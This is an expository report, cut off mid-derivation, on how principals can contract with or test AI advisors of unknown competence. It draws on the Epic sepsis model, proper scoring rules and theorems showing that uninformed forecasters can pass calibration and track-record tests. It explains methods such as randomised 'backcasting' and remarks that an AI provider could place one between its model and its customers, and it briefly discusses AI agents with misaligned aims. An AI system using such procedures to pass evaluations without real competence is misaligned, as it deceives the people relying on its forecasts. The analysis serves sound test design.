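# Contracts and mechanisms for delegating decisions to AI advisors of unknown competence

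## The problem of relying on an advisor whose competence you cannot see

People and organisations act on advice from AI systems in medicine, finance and many other fields, often with no way to tell whether a system is competent on the question at hand. Economists have studied the same problem with human experts. They ask whether someone who needs advice can set terms, such as a payment, a penalty or a test, under which only an advisor with expertise gains by claiming it. Most of their theorems are about experts in general, but were developed with humans in mind. Whether a theorem applies to an AI system depends on what the system (or the company behind it) stands to gain or lose, and on what information it has about its own ability.

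Hospitals that use software to predict sepsis face the problem in a fairly pure form. Sepsis, in which the response to an infection damages the patient's own organs, is a leading cause of death among hospital patients in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's fact sheet gave an accuracy of 76 to 83 percent. Researchers at Michigan Medicine checked the model on nearly 40,000 of their own hospital stays and got 63 percent, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. (The percentage is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 50 is a coin toss.)

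Epic released a second version in 2022 and reported 83 to 86 percent from three test sites. This time the figure roughly held up. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) measured 82 to 92 percent over 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Even so, when the alarm was set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 of every 100 patients it flagged had sepsis.

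A hospital reading the sales figures would have had trouble telling these two products apart. The advertised ranges meet at 83 percent, but researchers at Michigan measured 63 percent for the first version and 82 percent for the second, in two studies that did not count in quite the same way. The counting method matters a lot: at Emory Healthcare, one of the four systems, the second version gets 90 percent if each hospital visit counts once and 76 percent if every score the model issues during the stay counts. For the first version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with results ranging from 47 percent, which is worse than chance, to 83 percent.

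The hospital can see each patient's score, the provider's claims, the price and, later, which patients turned out to have sepsis. It cannot see inside a proprietary model or directly observe whether the scores contain anything its own doctors don't already know. A single outcome is weak evidence, because a patient's estimated risk of 20 percent may still have been right even if the patient falls ill. Thousands of outcomes are much more informative, but Wong and colleagues collected theirs after the four health systems had already started using the model. Someone who wants advice on a merger or a lawsuit has even less evidence to use, since they may get only one outcome, years later.

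### Principal, advisor and contract

The hospital is the *principal*, the party that needs a decision made and sets the terms. The *advisor* is the party whose advice the principal uses. This is the AI model or, where money is concerned, the model's *provider* (here Epic), because only the provider can receive a payment or lose a lawsuit. An *informed advisor* knows, or can find out, more about the outcome than the principal does. The second sepsis model seems to fit this definition, since its accuracy was still 80 to 90 percent when Wong and colleagues counted only the scores that came before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

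An *uninformed advisor* knows no more than the principal but may claim to know more. Much of the literature calls this advisor a charlatan, though writers differ on how ignorant the charlatan is. In *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2011), the charlatan "knows nothing more than Alice does", where Alice is the principal, so it may know the average rate of sepsis as well as she does. *Contracts and uncertainty* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2007) assumes an uninformed expert with no idea of the probabilities.

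A *contract* is a rule that sets what the advisor gains or loses for each combination of report and outcome. In Olszewski and Sandroni's basic model, the expert announces the probability of an event, then receives one amount if it happens and another if it doesn't. Either amount may be negative. If he declines the contract, he gets his *outside option*, which is usually set to zero. He accepts if he expects to get at least that much from the contract.

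A *screening contract* is one that informed advisors accept and uninformed advisors decline, so the principal learns something from the signature alone, before any outcome comes in. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, distinguish two grades, both of which require every expert to be willing to accept. A contract *screens* if a charlatan would decline it under at least one opinion about the odds, and it *strongly screens* if he would decline it under every opinion. Many charlatans can still accept a contract that meets only the weaker definition, so it matters which grade a positive result is about.

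### Hidden competence, hidden effort and hidden aims

A principal may be unable to see an advisor's actions as well as its competence. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) applies the usual economic distinction between hidden characteristics and hidden actions to an organisation that adopts a language model. Before the deal, the organisation cannot tell how good the model is. Economists call the result adverse selection, as in George Akerlof's used-car market, where buyers cannot tell good cars from bad and the sellers of good ones leave. After the deal, the organisation cannot check what the agent does, and the agent may cut corners, which economists call moral hazard.

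Hidden effort has been studied extensively. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard model, in which an agent chooses among actions that cost it different amounts, the principal sees only the result, and payments tied to results make the costly action worthwhile. An AI provider would be shirking in this sense if it quietly answered questions with a cheaper model. But a contract that deters shirking can be useless against charlatans. In the standard model, payments never fall below zero (a strict form of *limited liability*, a cap on how much the advisor can lose), and the agent can always do nothing at no cost, so it never has a reason to decline the contract and a guesser will sign too.

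Hidden aims are a further problem, which worries writers on AI more than writers on credit ratings. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats an AI agent's preferences and capabilities as two separate unknowns. In its examples, the human wants an action as close as possible to the right one, while the AI wants an action shifted from it by some distance *b*. An AI with perfect information and a large *b* would pass any test of competence and still give bad advice, so screening out charlatans does not solve misalignment.

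Bergemann and colleagues also assume that an AI can hide a capability but cannot fake one. This is reasonable for a skill like writing a working program, because a system that lacks the skill will fail the test. It is much less reasonable for forecasting, because any system can print "20 percent". The rest of this report is about hidden competence of this kind, where claims are easy to make and hard to check. It discusses the advisor's effort and aims where they complicate this problem.

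### The Brier score, and why honesty is not enough

Anyone relying on an advisor must also get it to report what it believes. Joshua Teitelbaum, writing in the legal review journal Jotwell in 2014, treats this as a moral hazard problem, separate from the charlatan problem. He thinks the meteorological statistician Glenn Brier solved the honesty problem in 1950, and that the charlatan problem is much harder.

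Brier wanted a way to grade forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) put it in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. He used squared error, so a forecaster who reports probability *p* gets a penalty of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster who believes the probability is *q* minimizes their expected penalty by reporting *q*. It is also strictly proper, because every other report has a higher expected penalty.

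Suppose an advisor believes a patient has a 20 percent chance of developing sepsis. If it reports 0.2, the penalty is 0.64 when sepsis develops and 0.04 when it doesn't, so the advisor expects a penalty of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Reporting a confident 0 raises the expected penalty to 0.20, and reporting a cautious 0.5 raises it to 0.25. In general, an advisor that believes the probability is *q* and reports *p* expects a penalty of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is the penalty added by misreporting, and it is zero when *p* = *q*. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event, so no report can remove it. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, gives this term as the minimum expected penalty.

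None of this gives an ignorant forecaster a reason to stay away. Levy (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* that a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets a Brier score of 0.25. The score is the same whatever happens, so the forecaster runs no risk. Suppose the hospital pays a fixed fee for each forecast and deducts $100 times the Brier score. The table shows what different advisors can expect. The last row uses the sepsis rate from Wong and colleagues' data, in which 3.3 percent of visits met the criteria.

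| Advisor | Report | Expected deduction | Left over from a $30 fee | Left over from a $20 fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that this patient's chance is 20% | 20% | $16 | $14 | $4 |
| Knows that this patient's chance is 50% | 50% | $25 | $5 | −$5 |
| Knows nothing | 50% | $25 | $5 | −$5 |
| Knows only the average rate | 3.3% | about $3 | about $27 | about $17 |

At a fee of $30, every advisor signs. At $20, the advisor who knows nothing declines, but so does every advisor whose honest answer lies between about 28 and 72 percent, including one who has looked at the data and correctly concluded that the chance is 50 percent. Those answers would be valuable warnings to a hospital that would otherwise have assumed 3 percent. The advisor who always reports the average rate does best on average over patients, because most patients are easy to get right. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that, in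 their setting, an uninformed expert will accept any contract that an informed one accepts.

### What an AI system can gain or lose

A contract rewards a human expert with money, but with an AI system the benefit can take at least three forms, which go to different parties.

Payment for an AI model's advice goes to its provider. Dütting and colleagues observe that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge by the token (a word or piece of a word) or by subscription, so the provider earns as much for a wrong answer as for a right one of the same length. A contract that paid by results would change this. Economic theory needs the least adjustment when the contract is with the provider, because a company can accept or decline an offer and pay a penalty. The penalty changes the model's advice only if the company then retrains, restricts or withdraws the model.

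During training, the benefit is reward, a number that a grading program computes for each answer and that the training procedure uses to make high-scoring answers more likely. Levy trained small language models to forecast real events, with rewards based on squared error and a logarithmic score. The model produces many answers to the same question, and training strengthens the ones that score above the group's average. In practice, this is a problem because scores depend partly on luck. A model that gives a one-in-six chance of rolling a six is right, but on any single roll some wrong answer will score better. When Levy trained a model twice on simulated yes-or-no outcomes, the results of one run were closer to those of training on the true probabilities, and the results of the other were closer to those of training with no reward for accuracy. His best results came from grading forecasts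 against prediction-market prices instead.

Reward differs from money in ways that matter for the theory. The developer can freely make a reward or penalty larger, so limited liability need not bind. But a model in training cannot turn the contract down. The nearest thing to declining is *abstention*, answering "I don't know", so a theorem about which agents sign a contract has to be restated in terms of which models answer.

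Once a model is in use, the benefit can be wider use and more permissions. Bergemann and colleagues treat granting permissions as an extreme kind of reward schedule, in which the principal either allows an action or forbids it, as when a user decides how much of a computer an AI agent may control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also treats delegation as a transfer of authority, which should depend on how well the system's capability matches the task. Being consulted more often benefits a provider that charges by use. It is less clear whether it benefits the model, since that depends on what training has led the model to pursue.

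Advisors often rely on other advisors. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes a client who relies on a wealth manager, who in turn relies on an AI system. The manager is therefore the client's agent and the AI system's principal. A contract that solves the problem between the manager and the AI provider may leave the client no better able to judge the competence behind the advice.

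### Two assumptions behind most of the theorems

Most of the theorems assume that the advisor knows its own type, meaning whether it is informed. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, for instance, the agent learns its type before it sends any message. The theorems make this assumption because a screening contract sorts advisors by how well they expect to do. An advisor that wrongly expects to do well will sign, and larger penalties will not deter it unless they also deter competent advisors with the same confidence.

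A provider knows its model's type only roughly. Epic had results for its sepsis model from three sites, and at the four that Wong and colleagues studied, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis was twice as high at one hospital system as at another. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that language models themselves overestimated their chances of success.

The theorems also assume that the advisor responds to incentives. Companies do so well enough for the theorems to be useful. Bergemann and colleagues point out that applying the assumption to a model need not involve any claim about what the model wants, because if its choices are coherent and stable, one can describe them *as if* they maximised something. The question is then how the model behaves, and the answer seems to depend on where the incentive is placed. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found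 that the leading models of the time largely ignored penalties for wrong answers when the prompt merely stated them, whereas putting the penalty into the training reward did change how often a model abstained. A contract that a user types into the chat window may therefore have no effect, even if the same terms would work when the developer builds them into training.

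## Why guessing can beat contracts and track-record tests

The $20 fee in the sepsis example deterred the advisor who knew nothing, but it also deterred advisors who correctly put a patient's chance near 50 percent. Olszewski and Sandroni proved in 2007 that, in their setting, no payment rule can deter uninformed experts without also deterring some informed ones. If every informed expert would accept a contract, an uninformed expert can choose his report at random in a way that makes the contract worth accepting whatever happens.

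The proof is about experts in general, but it also applies to an AI provider that can decline an offer, cares about money and can randomise its reports. Much the same argument shows that guessing can beat most tests based on a track record, including the popular check of whether events forecast at 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time.

### The model

The principal faces an event that either happens (outcome 1) or doesn't (outcome 0). She has two actions, one suited to each outcome, and no idea how likely the event is. An informed expert has a signal *p* that is within a small distance ε of the true probability. As described earlier, the contract's payment depends on the reported probability and the outcome.

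Olszewski and Sandroni make the principal's task as easy as they can. They assume that an informed expert always tells the truth, so the contract doesn't have to be a proper scoring rule. They also assume that the principal is willing to pay large sums, and that the uninformed expert is extremely cautious and signs only if he expects to come out ahead under every possible probability of the event. A contract that fails to deter this expert is unlikely to deter a bolder one, who would sign more readily.

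They also need the technical assumption that whenever the expert has to pay the principal, he loses at least some minimum amount η (if only the time it takes to pay). An informed expert is slightly unsure of *p*, so he signs only if the deal would still be acceptable with the losing outcome slightly more likely than he thinks. If he is risk neutral, raising the probability of that outcome by ε lowers his expected payoff by at least εη. So if he signs, he must expect a small surplus δ at *p* itself.

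Suppose that for every *p* from 0 to 1, an expert who knows that the event has probability *p* expects at least δ more from the contract than from declining it. Then, by the theorem, an uninformed expert can choose reports at random in a way that does better on average than declining, both if the event happens and if it doesn't.

### A contract that loses to a coin flip

Olszewski and Sandroni illustrate this with a contract that looks as if it should work. In effect, the expert bets on whichever outcome his report favours. With δ set to 0.1, an expert who reports less than 50 percent receives *p*² + 1.1 if the event doesn't happen and (1 − *p*)² − 1.4 if it does. An expert who reports 50 percent or more receives (1 − *p*)² + 1.1 if the event happens and *p*² − 1.4 if it doesn't.

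| Report | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.40 | 1.10 |
| 20% | −0.76 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 1.35 | −1.15 |
| 80% | 1.14 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 1.10 | −0.40 |
| Coin flip between 0% and 100% | 0.35 on average | 0.35 on average |

Every honest informed expert expects to gain. For *p* below one half, his expected payment is 1.1 − 1.5*p* − *p*², and above one half the same formula applies with 1 − *p* in place of *p*. His expected payment ranges from 1.10 when he is certain of the outcome to 0.10 when he knows that the chance is exactly 50 percent.

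An uninformed expert who settles on a single report is worse off, because each report has an outcome under which he pays at least 0.40. If he thinks the true probability could be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent, for example, every report has a negative expected payment in the worst case. A cautious charlatan who considers only fixed reports will therefore decline the contract, as the principal wants.

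But he can flip a coin and report 0 percent on heads and 100 percent on tails. Whether or not the event happens, he has an equal chance of getting 1.10 for a correct report or −0.40 for a wrong one, which averages 0.35. His expected payoff therefore doesn't depend on the event's probability. He will still lose 0.40 half the time, but he knows the odds exactly because he created the gamble. He also expects more than the honest expert who knows that the chance is 50 percent.

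### The proof as a game against Nature

The coin flip works here because the example is symmetrical. Olszewski and Sandroni use an imagined game between the expert and Nature to show that some lottery over reports works against any contract that satisfies the theorem's conditions. Nature picks the probability *q* of the event to minimize the expert's earnings, and the expert picks a lottery over reports.

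Suppose first that Nature chooses *q* and the expert sees it before he reports. He can then report *q*, as an informed expert would. By assumption, an informed expert gains at least δ at every *q*, so the expert can gain at least δ whatever Nature chooses.

Now reverse the order, so that the expert commits himself to a lottery and Nature replies with the worst *q* for him. Moving first is usually a handicap, as anyone who has tried it in rock-paper-scissors knows. But the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 and Ky Fan later generalised, shows that the handicap disappears if the player can move first with a lottery instead of a fixed choice. It applies here because the expert's expected payoff is linear in *q* and in the probabilities of his lottery. The expert therefore has a lottery that gains him nearly δ against every *q*. (The proof uses δ/2 to be safe, since he may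 be able to approach δ without reaching it.)

"Every *q*" includes 1, where the event is certain, and 0, where it is impossible. The lottery therefore has a positive average payoff whether or not the event happens, so even the most cautious charlatan will sign. In the example, Nature's best choice is a probability of 50 percent. No report earns more than 0.35 on average against that, so the charlatan can't do better than the coin flip.

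It may seem odd to worry about charlatans who toss coins, when most of them have opinions and stick to them. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that the theorem covers these as well. The most that a charlatan can guarantee himself by randomising equals the lowest payoff he would expect under any opinion he might hold. If a coin-tossing charlatan can guarantee a gain, then, an opinionated one will expect a gain too and will sign without tossing anything. The reason is that whatever odds a charlatan believes in, some expert may hold the same odds, and the contract has to be acceptable to that expert. (Their argument assumes that experts can't investigate further after signing.)

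### The expert whose knowledge is worthless

Only one step of the proof uses the informed experts' willingness to sign, the step where the expert replies to Nature's *q* by reporting it. This step requires the contract to be acceptable at every *q*, including those where the expert's knowledge is of no use to the principal. Olszewski and Peski, in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, identify this requirement as the weakness. In practice, a principal has a default decision that she would take without an expert. The 2007 model omits this decision, so it requires a contract that is profitable even for an expert whose forecasts would not change what the principal does.

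In the hospital, this advisor carefully examines a patient's record and concludes that the risk of sepsis is 3 percent, as the hospital had already assumed. Its work changes nothing, but the contract must still offer terms it will accept. An advisor that looks at nothing and quotes the average will accept those terms too.

The principal in the example tries to attract even experts who know that the chance is exactly 50 percent, but they can't help her choose between her two actions, because both are then equally good. Suppose she stops trying to attract them and cuts every payment by 0.50. Honest experts who know that the chance is below 25 percent or above 75 percent still expect to earn at least 0.16. The coin flip now loses 0.15 on average, and no other lottery guarantees a better result, so the cautious charlatan declines. But honest experts whose answer lies between about 33 and 67 percent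 decline too. The cut also doesn't deter charlatans with strong opinions. One who is wrongly convinced that the event is almost certain still expects to profit.

I read the theorem more as a limit on contracts than as proof that they are useless. A contract that attracts every informed expert will also attract charlatans, so a principal who wants to keep charlatans out has to accept losing some informed experts.

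### More data and bigger contracts

Olszewski and Sandroni extend the result to a contract that runs over many periods. Before any data come in, the expert hands over a complete theory, which gives the probability of the next outcome after every possible history. Payments in each period can depend on this theory and on all the outcomes so far. They assume that the expert discounts future payoffs and that the contract is bounded, meaning that for each theory there is a cap on the size of payments in either direction.

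Here too, if an expert who knows the true theory always expects to gain at least δ, then an uninformed expert can draw a theory at random from a finite list and gain on average along every possible sequence of outcomes. The minimax theorem applies because payments are capped. With the cap and discounting, the distant future hardly affects the total, so two sequences that agree for long enough lead to almost the same total payment. Real contracts have such a cap because no advisor can pay an unlimited penalty.

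A hospital with thousands of outcomes can tell a good sepsis model from a useless one if it is willing to assume that next year's patients will be broadly like last year's. The theorem instead allows outcomes to follow any process, including one that changes completely from day to day, so a long record may reveal nothing about what comes next.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

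A track-record test is in effect a contract with two payoffs, one for passing and one for failing. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, begin with a simple test. A forecaster states the chance of rain every day and fails if, after enough days, his average forecast is too far from the actual share of rainy days.

An ignorant forecaster can beat this test by giving a 50 percent chance of rain on the first day. After that, he says 100 percent if his forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0 percent if they add up to more. This amounts to predicting, with complete certainty, that each day's weather will be the same as the day before. The sum of his forecasts always differs from the number of rainy days by exactly half a day, so after 100 days his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual share of rainy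 days. This is true even if rain and sunshine alternate, in which case every forecast after the first is completely wrong.

Calibration is a more demanding standard because it is judged separately at each forecast value. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days when he says 70 percent, on about 20 percent of the days when he says 20 percent, and so on. Forecasters like to publish evidence of their calibration. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) reproduces a chart from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight in which events happened 9 percent of the time across 107,962 forecasts of 10 percent.

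Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the weather, whatever the weather turns out to be. They too describe forecasting as a game against Nature. The forecaster wins if he can randomise his forecasts. Otherwise Nature wins, for instance by making it rain exactly on the days when he gives rain a chance of less than 50 percent.

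Foster and Hart give a very simple method for doing this. The forecaster chooses from a fixed list of values and tracks the error of each, which is the share of rainy days among those when he announced it, minus the value itself. A value he hasn't used yet has an error of zero. If any value has an error of zero, he announces it. Otherwise, he finds two neighbouring values where it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one, and picks between them at random, with chances inversely proportional to the size of their errors. Such a pair must exist because it can't rain less than 0 percent or more than 100 percent of the time.

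Here is how this might go with only three values on the list. Errors are in percentage points.

| Day | Error at 0% | Error at 50% | Error at 100% | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unused | unused | unused | 0% | rain |
| 2 | +100 | unused | unused | 50% | dry |
| 3 | +100 | −50 | unused | 100% | dry |
| 4 | +100 | −50 | −100 | 0% (chance 1/3) or 50% (chance 2/3); draws 50% | rain |
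| 5 | +100 | 0 | −100 | 50% | rain |
| 6 | +100 | +17 | −100 | 50% (chance 6/7) or 100% (chance 1/7); draws 50% | dry |
| 7 | +100 | 0 | −100 | 50% | dry |
| 8 | +100 | −10 | −100 | 0% (chance 1/11) or 50% (chance 10/11); draws 50% | rain |

After eight days, the forecaster has said 50 percent six times, and it rained on three of those days. His mistakes on days 1 and 3 stay on the record but count for less as the record grows. If it then rained every day, the error at 50 percent would become positive and the draws would move him towards saying 100 percent.

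The method works because it balances today's likely error against past ones. Write *e*(*c*) for the error at forecast *c*, and let *a* be 1 if it rains today and 0 if it doesn't. Roughly, today's forecast worsens the record when *e*(*c*) × (*a* − *c*) is positive, because today's miss is then in the same direction as the earlier misses at that value. The forecaster draws *c*₁ with probability *p*₁ and the next value up, *c*₂, with probability *p*₂, chosen so that *p*₁*e*(*c*₁) + *p*₂*e*(*c*₂) = 0. The average of *e*(*c*) × (*a* − *c*) is then *p*₁*e*(*c*₁) × (*c*₂ − *c*₁), which does not depend on the weather and is small if the two values are close together. If the listed forecasts are 2 percentage points apart, the method guarantees an average calibration error of at most 1 point in the long run.

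Foster and Hart suggest calling this "backcasting", since the forecaster is repairing his past record and not predicting anything. The randomness is also hard to notice. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) describes an earlier method of the same type, in which the randomness "only hides the last digit of the forecast".

Such a procedure needs only a tally and some arithmetic, so an AI provider that learns the outcomes could easily place one between its model and its customers. Outcomes may depend on the forecast, as when doctors treat the patients a model has flagged, and this can undermine a method that relies on keeping its random draw hidden. But Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can pass without randomising, even when outcomes react to the forecast, if the test treats nearby forecasts alike instead of keeping separate records for 69.9 and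 70 percent.

### What calibration is worth, and what it misses

Calibration can still be useful to a principal. Foster and Hart imagine a traveller who hears the chance of rain in an unfamiliar city. If the city's forecasts are calibrated, she can apply her own rule, such as taking an umbrella above 70 percent, without studying the local forecasters. They also describe a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was not calibrated, so the team using it had learned to buy more than it suggested. When the company switched to a calibrated and much more accurate model, it lost money until the team stopped buying extra.

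*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Suppose someone always takes the action that would be best if the forecast were true. If the forecasts are calibrated, in the long run she could not have done noticeably better by switching to another action whenever she heard a particular forecast. This holds for all decisions with bounded payoffs at once. An ignorant but calibrated advisor is therefore fairly harmless to a principal who would otherwise have done the same thing every day, but it can do real harm to one who ignores her own, better information to follow it.

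The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a *refinement* term. Expertise is reflected in the refinement term, which measures how well the forecaster sorts days into groups with different outcomes. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One alternates correctly between 100 and 0 percent, and the other always says 50 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. The paper therefore recommends using the Brier score to identify experts, since a forecaster can always make the calibration term small.

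I think this is good advice for comparing forecasters, but a pass mark based on the Brier score has the same problem as the $20 fee. If rain is as unpredictable as a coin toss, any pass mark strict enough to fail the ignorant forecaster will also fail an expert who knows it is.

### Most other tests fail for the same reason

A test *passes the truth* if a forecaster who reports the true probabilities is very likely to pass, whatever those probabilities are. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni showed that an ignorant forecaster can also pass any such test with high probability, provided the test is decided after a finite number of periods. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) starts from this result.

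In the game against Nature, a forecaster who knew which process Nature had chosen could pass the test by reporting it. The minimax theorem then implies that a forecaster who doesn't know the process can choose forecasts at random, with suitable probabilities, and be about as likely to pass whichever process Nature chose. The requirement that the test pass the truth plays the same role as the requirement that every informed expert accept the contract. It forces the principal to pass an expert who truthfully reports that nothing useful can be predicted.

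An ignorant forecaster can sometimes pass a test with a simple random strategy. Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, considers a principal who chooses a benchmark and passes anyone who gave the actual sequence of outcomes a higher probability than the benchmark did. The forecaster can start with the benchmark's probabilities, pick one possible sequence at random, set its probability to zero and raise the others in proportion. He then fails only if the sequence he ruled out occurs. For ten days of rain or no rain, there are 1,024 possible sequences, so he passes with a probability of about 99.9 percent.

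Adding more tests doesn't necessarily help. Lehrer (2001) showed in *Any Inspection is Manipulable* that a forecaster who knows which calibration tests he faces can pass a countably infinite list of them at once. The list could include every such test that a computer can run, although no computer could then carry out the forecaster's method.

### Tests that do keep ignorant forecasters out

Some tests escape these results, but they need more than the outcomes so far and the forecasts that the expert has made along the way. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) call a test *future-independent* if it uses only this information. They prove that an ignorant forecaster can pass every future-independent test that passes an expert who reports the true probabilities, even if the principal can collect data for as long as she likes.

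To do better, she needs the expert's complete theory in advance, including what he would forecast after events that never happen. She can then count a claim such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after" against him today. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg found the first test that uses such claims to reject ignorant forecasters while passing the true theory, and Olszewski and Sandroni later constructed another.

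These tests also have to run without a deadline for passing a theory, which makes them much less useful. They can reject a theory at some point, but they never confirm by a set date that it has passed. Pomatto notes that if the principal sets a deadline for both verdicts, an ignorant forecaster can again pass any test that the true theory would pass, even if he has to submit a complete theory.

Part of the difficulty goes away with an AI model, because a principal with access to it can run it on as many invented histories as her computing budget allows. Nobody can get a human forecaster to say what he would predict after every possible history. The lack of a deadline is still a problem. A hospital that has to decide this year whether to buy a sepsis model gains little from a test that might eventually show a model is bad but never confirms that one is good.

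The principal can also rule out some processes from the start, instead of trying to pass every true theory. An observer who doesn't know which of the permitted processes is at work could forecast by averaging over them. Pomatto shows that a good test exists if some such average gives forecasts sufficiently different from those of every permitted process. The principal can then use that average as her benchmark and pass anyone who gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than it did. The trick of declaring one sequence impossible no longer guarantees success, because she can reject any theory not on the permitted list.

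This is probably the most practical of the escapes, but it requires the principal to know something about the process already. Olszewski and Sandroni doubt that she usually does, at least for economic variables such as inflation. They add that if she knew the process was simple, such as independent draws with the same odds, she could learn those odds from the data and wouldn't need an expert. A hospital may be better placed than an economist, because it can reasonably assume some stability from year to year and still need help working out which patients are at risk.

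### How much computing power it takes to cheat

The theorems show that a winning lottery exists, but not that anyone can find it. Hu and Shmaya (2013), in *Expressible inspections*, observe that a test must be computable to be usable, and the same is true of a strategy for beating one. The calibration method needs only simple arithmetic, but Fortnow and Vohra show that other tests can be far harder to beat.

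One of their tests treats the sequence of outcomes as a code for a whole number followed by a list of its possible prime factors. A forecaster fails only if the list is correct and he gave it a probability below some small ε after seeing the number. An expert who knows the true probabilities will rarely fail, because outcomes he considers unlikely rarely happen. To be safe on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster would have to give a probability of at least ε to the correct factors of any number that might come up. He could then factor any such number by drawing from his own forecasts roughly 1/ε times, but much of modern encryption relies on factoring large numbers being infeasible. The principal can check the factors easily by multiplying them together and confirming that they are prime.

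Fortnow and Vohra also describe a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only if he could solve every problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and many are thought to be harder than factoring. Fortnow and Vohra conclude that Sandroni's theorem has "little relevance to the testing of practical forecasting algorithms".

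That seems too optimistic. The factoring test passes everyone unless the data happen to encode a correct factorisation, and rainfall or patient records won't do this for numbers large enough to be hard to factor. A principal who used it to test sepsis models would pass every provider. She needs a test that is hard to game on the data she has, and the proofs don't supply one.

By contrast, *Can theories be tested?* assumes that a polynomial-time algorithm generates the outcomes, which roughly means that the computation stays manageable as the data grow. Under this assumption, Chung, Lui and Pass (2013) prove that an ignorant forecaster with similarly limited computing power can pass, with high probability, every polynomial-time test that passes the truth. Fortnow and Vohra concede that their own proofs rely on Nature being able to follow complicated distributions, but reply that it would be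 enough for Nature to choose two large primes at random and reveal their product before the primes themselves. That doesn't sound very demanding. The two results are compatible only because they model a computationally limited Nature in different ways, and it's not obvious which model is closer to a hospital ward. Either way, an AI provider is likely to have far more computing power than the customer testing it.

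## Conditions under which a contract does keep uninformed advisors out

The 2007 theorem depends on there being an expert whose honest answer is the same as an ignorant person's guess. A principal can therefore keep charlatans out if no expert is in that position, or if the experts who start there can change that.

Economists have proved that a contract can keep uninformed advisors out under either of two conditions. Babaioff and colleagues restrict the possible odds so that an expert's answer never matches the guess an uninformed person would make. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2025), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, allow an expert who initially knows no more than a charlatan to gather more information. Both results are about experts in general, not AI advisors in particular.

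### Odds with a gap in the middle

Suppose an event has either a 20 or an 80 percent chance of happening, and the two cases are equally likely. An informed advisor knows which it is. The principal and the charlatan know only the two possibilities, so they put the chance at the average, 50 percent. The principal offers a bet in which the advisor predicts whether the event will happen, earning 1 if the prediction is correct and losing 2 if it is wrong.

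The informed advisor makes the more likely call and is right 80 percent of the time, so it expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and signs. The uninformed advisor is right half the time whatever it says, even if it tosses a coin, so it expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 and declines.

Adding a third possibility, that the chance is exactly 50 percent, and making all three equally likely leaves the average at 50 percent. An expert who knows that the true chance is 50 percent expects to lose 0.5 on the bet, as the charlatan does, and declines it. The principal can get him to accept by raising every payment by 0.5, so that a correct call earns 1.5 and a wrong one costs 1.5. But the charlatan then breaks even and signs too. No payment rule can separate them, because they believe the same thing about the event and so value any contract equally.

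Screening is possible when three conditions hold. The true probability must come from a restricted set that the principal knows. She and the charlatan must share the same prior belief about which member of the set is the true one. And the average under that prior must lie outside the set. Babaioff and colleagues relate their conditions to convexity, which for a yes-or-no event means that the set has no gaps. If every probability from 20 to 80 percent is possible, the average always falls within that range, so an expert might hold the same estimate. If the range has a gap, the average can fall inside it.

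One argument is that knowing a hidden probability doesn't make someone a valuable expert. The principal loses little by excluding an informed advisor who would report 50 percent, because that report wouldn't help her decide. In the two-value example, no such advisor exists.

### Deriving the contract from a squared error

The bet suits a symmetrical example, and the principal learns from it only which outcome the advisor thinks is more likely. A contract based on the Brier score works for any restricted set, and she also learns the advisor's probability.

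Let *m* be the prior average, *r* the advisor's report and *y* the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). The principal compares the advisor's squared error with the error of someone who simply reports *m*, multiplies the difference by a stake *k* and subtracts an entry fee *c*:

payment = *k* × [(*m* − *y*)² − (*r* − *y*)²] − *c*

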